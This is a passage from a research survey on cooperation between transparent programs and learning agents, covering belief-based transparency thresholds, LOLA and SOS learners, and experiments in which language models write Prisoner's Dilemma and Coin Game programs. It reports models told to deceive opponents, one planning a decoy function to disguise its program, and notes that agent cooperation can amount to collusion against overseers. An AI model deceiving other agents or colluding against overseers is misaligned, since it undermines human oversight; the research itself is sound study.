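Duclaux and colleagues then gave the same eight programs beliefs about their opponents instead of the opponents' source code. They used the transparency maps and the caution rule described earlier. Here α is the total probability a program must assign to acceptable opponents before it cooperates.

To compare maps, Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency by the share of uncertainty about the opponent that a map removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions. A map that always narrowed the choice to two equally likely programs would leave 1 bit of uncertainty, so its transparency would be 2/3. A map with transparency 0 reveals nothing about the opponent, and one with transparency 1 identifies the opponent's program exactly.

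With α at 0.8 and beliefs based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, to the nearest hundredth tested:

| Caution (α) | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code structure |
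|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The jump is sudden partly because each program switches from defection to cooperation as soon as the believed probability that its opponent is cooperative reaches α, even though that probability can change gradually as transparency rises.

The beliefs are also spread over programs that resemble the real opponent. OBot, for example, acts differently from DUPOC against only two of the eight programs. A program that faces DUPOC may therefore believe it could well be facing OBot, with which DUPOC would not cooperate. A more cautious program needs a clearer signal to rule this out. When α is 1, even a tiny probability of facing an uncooperative program prevents cooperation. The maps give every program some probability unless transparency is complete, so full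 cooperation requires a transparency of exactly 1.

Beliefs based on code structure supported cooperation at lower transparency than the other kind of belief when α was 0.7 or less, but required higher transparency when α was 0.8 or 0.9. Two signals can remove the same amount of uncertainty but leave different pairs of programs hard to tell apart, and confusing DUPOC with TitForTatBot does less harm than confusing it with OBot.

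Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of transparency in the experiments based on behaviour, such as 0.13 to 0.15 when α was 0.8. In these ranges, CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot each became more common in turn, and the population never settled. On average, about a fifth of encounters there ended in mutual cooperation.

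Duclaux and colleagues claim a single threshold only under their default assumption about the starred payoffs. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency. There was no fully cooperative equilibrium between these ranges and the high levels, so raising transparency could remove full cooperation before restoring it.

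In this part of the study, the inefficiency comes from missing information and the programs' caution. Two programs defect because neither can identify the other with enough confidence, although they would cooperate if each were told the other's identity. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI oversight, where less transparency may be desirable because cooperation between agents can mean collusion against their overseers.

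### Agents that learn while they read each other

Replicator dynamics change how common each program is but leave the programs themselves unchanged. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents that gradually adjust their own rules of play. The work first appeared in 2020. Each agent's policy consists of four probabilities:

- the probability that it predicts the other agent's move before choosing its own, which can't exceed 0.999;
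- the probability that it cooperates when it makes no prediction;
- the probability that it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
- the probability that it cooperates after predicting defection.

The limit of 0.999 prevents an endless chain of predictions. The available policies include grounded simulation with *e* = 0.001, which has probabilities of 0.999, 1, 1 and 0.

The agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, adjust their policies and play again. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 30 and mutual defection gives each 10. A lone defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 0. A "naive" learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the other agent's policy stayed the same. An "opponent-aware" learner can see the other agent's parameters, so it takes into account that the other is learning too, and that a change in its own policy will affect what the other learns.

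Naive learners ended up always defecting, even though they could predict each other and a cooperative policy was available. In a further test, Hutter started two naive learners close to grounded simulation. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. An agent gains slightly by cooperating unconditionally when the other agent nearly always copies the cooperation it predicts, because unconditional cooperation never sets off a chain of retaliation by mistake. But as the agent's cooperation becomes less conditional, the other agent has less reason to cooperate.

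Opponent-aware learners avoided this problem. Hutter tested two existing methods, LOLA and SOS. Both estimate how the other agent will change its policy, based on an assumed size for that agent's next learning step. Two LOLA learners almost always cooperated when they assumed a step about three times the real size, with an average payoff of 29.8. Much smaller or larger assumed steps led to worse results, with an average payoff of 23.9 at 30 times the real size.

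Hutter also treated the choice of learner as a game between the people who deploy the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner that assumed a step three times the real size was close to the best choice against every other learner tested. People who cared only about their own payoffs could therefore choose it, and their agents would still cooperate.

The results were much worse in Chicken. In Hutter's version, each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. When two naive learners played, one ended up always swerving and the other always going straight, for an average of 20 each across the experiments. Opponent-aware learners could push the other agent into swerving. A LOLA learner that assumed three times the real step averaged 33 against one that assumed the real step, which averaged only 9.8. When both assumed three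 times the real step, the average was about 21, hardly better than for naive learners.

In some experiments, both learners went straight and got −30. This happened when they used a simplified approximation of the LOLA or SOS calculation and assumed that the other would take large learning steps. Each expected the other to swerve, so neither learned to do so. They failed because each was wrong about how the other's policy would change through learning, even though each had complete access to the other's current policy.

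Learning was also an obstacle in the 2023 experiments with similarity scores described earlier, although those networks received only a single number and did not predict each other's moves.

### Can language models read strategic code?

By 2025, researchers could ask language models to write the programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites Hutter as showing that transparent learning agents don't reach cooperative equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is true of Hutter's naive learners, but the opponent-aware learners did learn to cooperate.

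Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They took 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the predictions.

To keep models from relying on descriptive names, the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In a harder version, they replaced nearly all the other names in the code with meaningless strings. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time with the original code and 84% with the scrambled code. Asking a model to reason step by step often helped a great deal, raising the accuracy of Mistral Small, a smaller model, from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that used random numbers were harder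 to predict.

These results show that models could often follow a program's logic, and newer models may do better. But an accuracy of 88% still means about one error in eight, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between two kinds of error with different consequences. An agent that mistakes a defector for a cooperator may be exploited, while one that makes the opposite mistake may turn away a willing partner.

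The test also measures only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. TitForTatBot's loss to OBot showed that an agent can determine this correctly and still make a bad decision.

### Language models that write programs

In the main experiments, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages:

1. Each model saw the history of the game and the program that its opponent had submitted in the previous stage.
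2. It described a strategy in words and then turned the description into a Python program.
3. The two programs played ten rounds of a game. While they played, each could read the other's current source code.
4. The models saw the results and wrote new programs for the next stage.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three objectives. Payoff maximisers had to maximise their own score. Cooperative maximisers had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive maximisers could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them, and were told that the opponent would see their code. The researchers ran every pairing of objectives ten times.

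One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour.

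Models of all three kinds generally scored highest against cooperative maximisers. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative maximisers, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. Deceptive maximisers did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

The objectives changed the programs the models wrote. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified each new program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative maximisers mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive maximisers tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program.

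In the Coin Game, one deceptive model identified that its opponent always moved towards a coin according to a fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, with a decoy function to disguise it as a simpler program. The final code made the prediction but left out the decoy. According to the model's analysis, the opponent's program inspected its rival's code only for a feature that had no bearing on how the rival would play, so access to the code gave the opponent no protection.

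In both games, programs inspected their opponent's current code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to each other between stages, by studying earlier programs and results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs also became simpler, and many were versions of tit for tat. Such programs can cooperate in a repeated game without reading any code, so these results are weak evidence that transparency itself produced cooperation.

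The cause of the inefficient outcomes is also unclear, because the models had different objectives, were adapting to opponents that changed at every stage, and may have misread some of the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured code reading in a separate test and did not trace lost points to particular misreadings. The 2026 study of similarity scores described earlier gives clearer evidence of misreading, because some models cooperated in response to scores that came from dice rolls or coin tosses.

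### Populations of language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics, but applied them to the three objectives rather than to individual programs. They measured the average payoff for each pairing and calculated which objectives would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive maximisers were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

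Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria. The calculation shows only whether a model with one of the other two objectives would do better, not whether some other program could exploit the population, which a proof of program equilibrium would settle. Duclaux and colleagues could check every deviation within their library, but a model that writes Python can choose from far more programs.

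### Cooperation based on similar code

In a final experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Unlike CliqueBot, which requires an exact match, these programs could use looser tests, such as searching the opponent's code for keywords. The copies wrote their programs separately, and each pair of programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

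Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Of the 58 defections, 57 came either in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. Cooperation was therefore very stable once both programs had started, and nearly all the loss came from failures to establish or restore it.

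The instructions asked for cooperative programs, so the figure doesn't measure how often a language model would choose to cooperate. They also suggested falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, so some of the cooperation may have come from the history of play instead of the similarity of the code. Two programs that used only keywords and code length would also be easy to deceive, since a defector could include the right words without changing how it plays.
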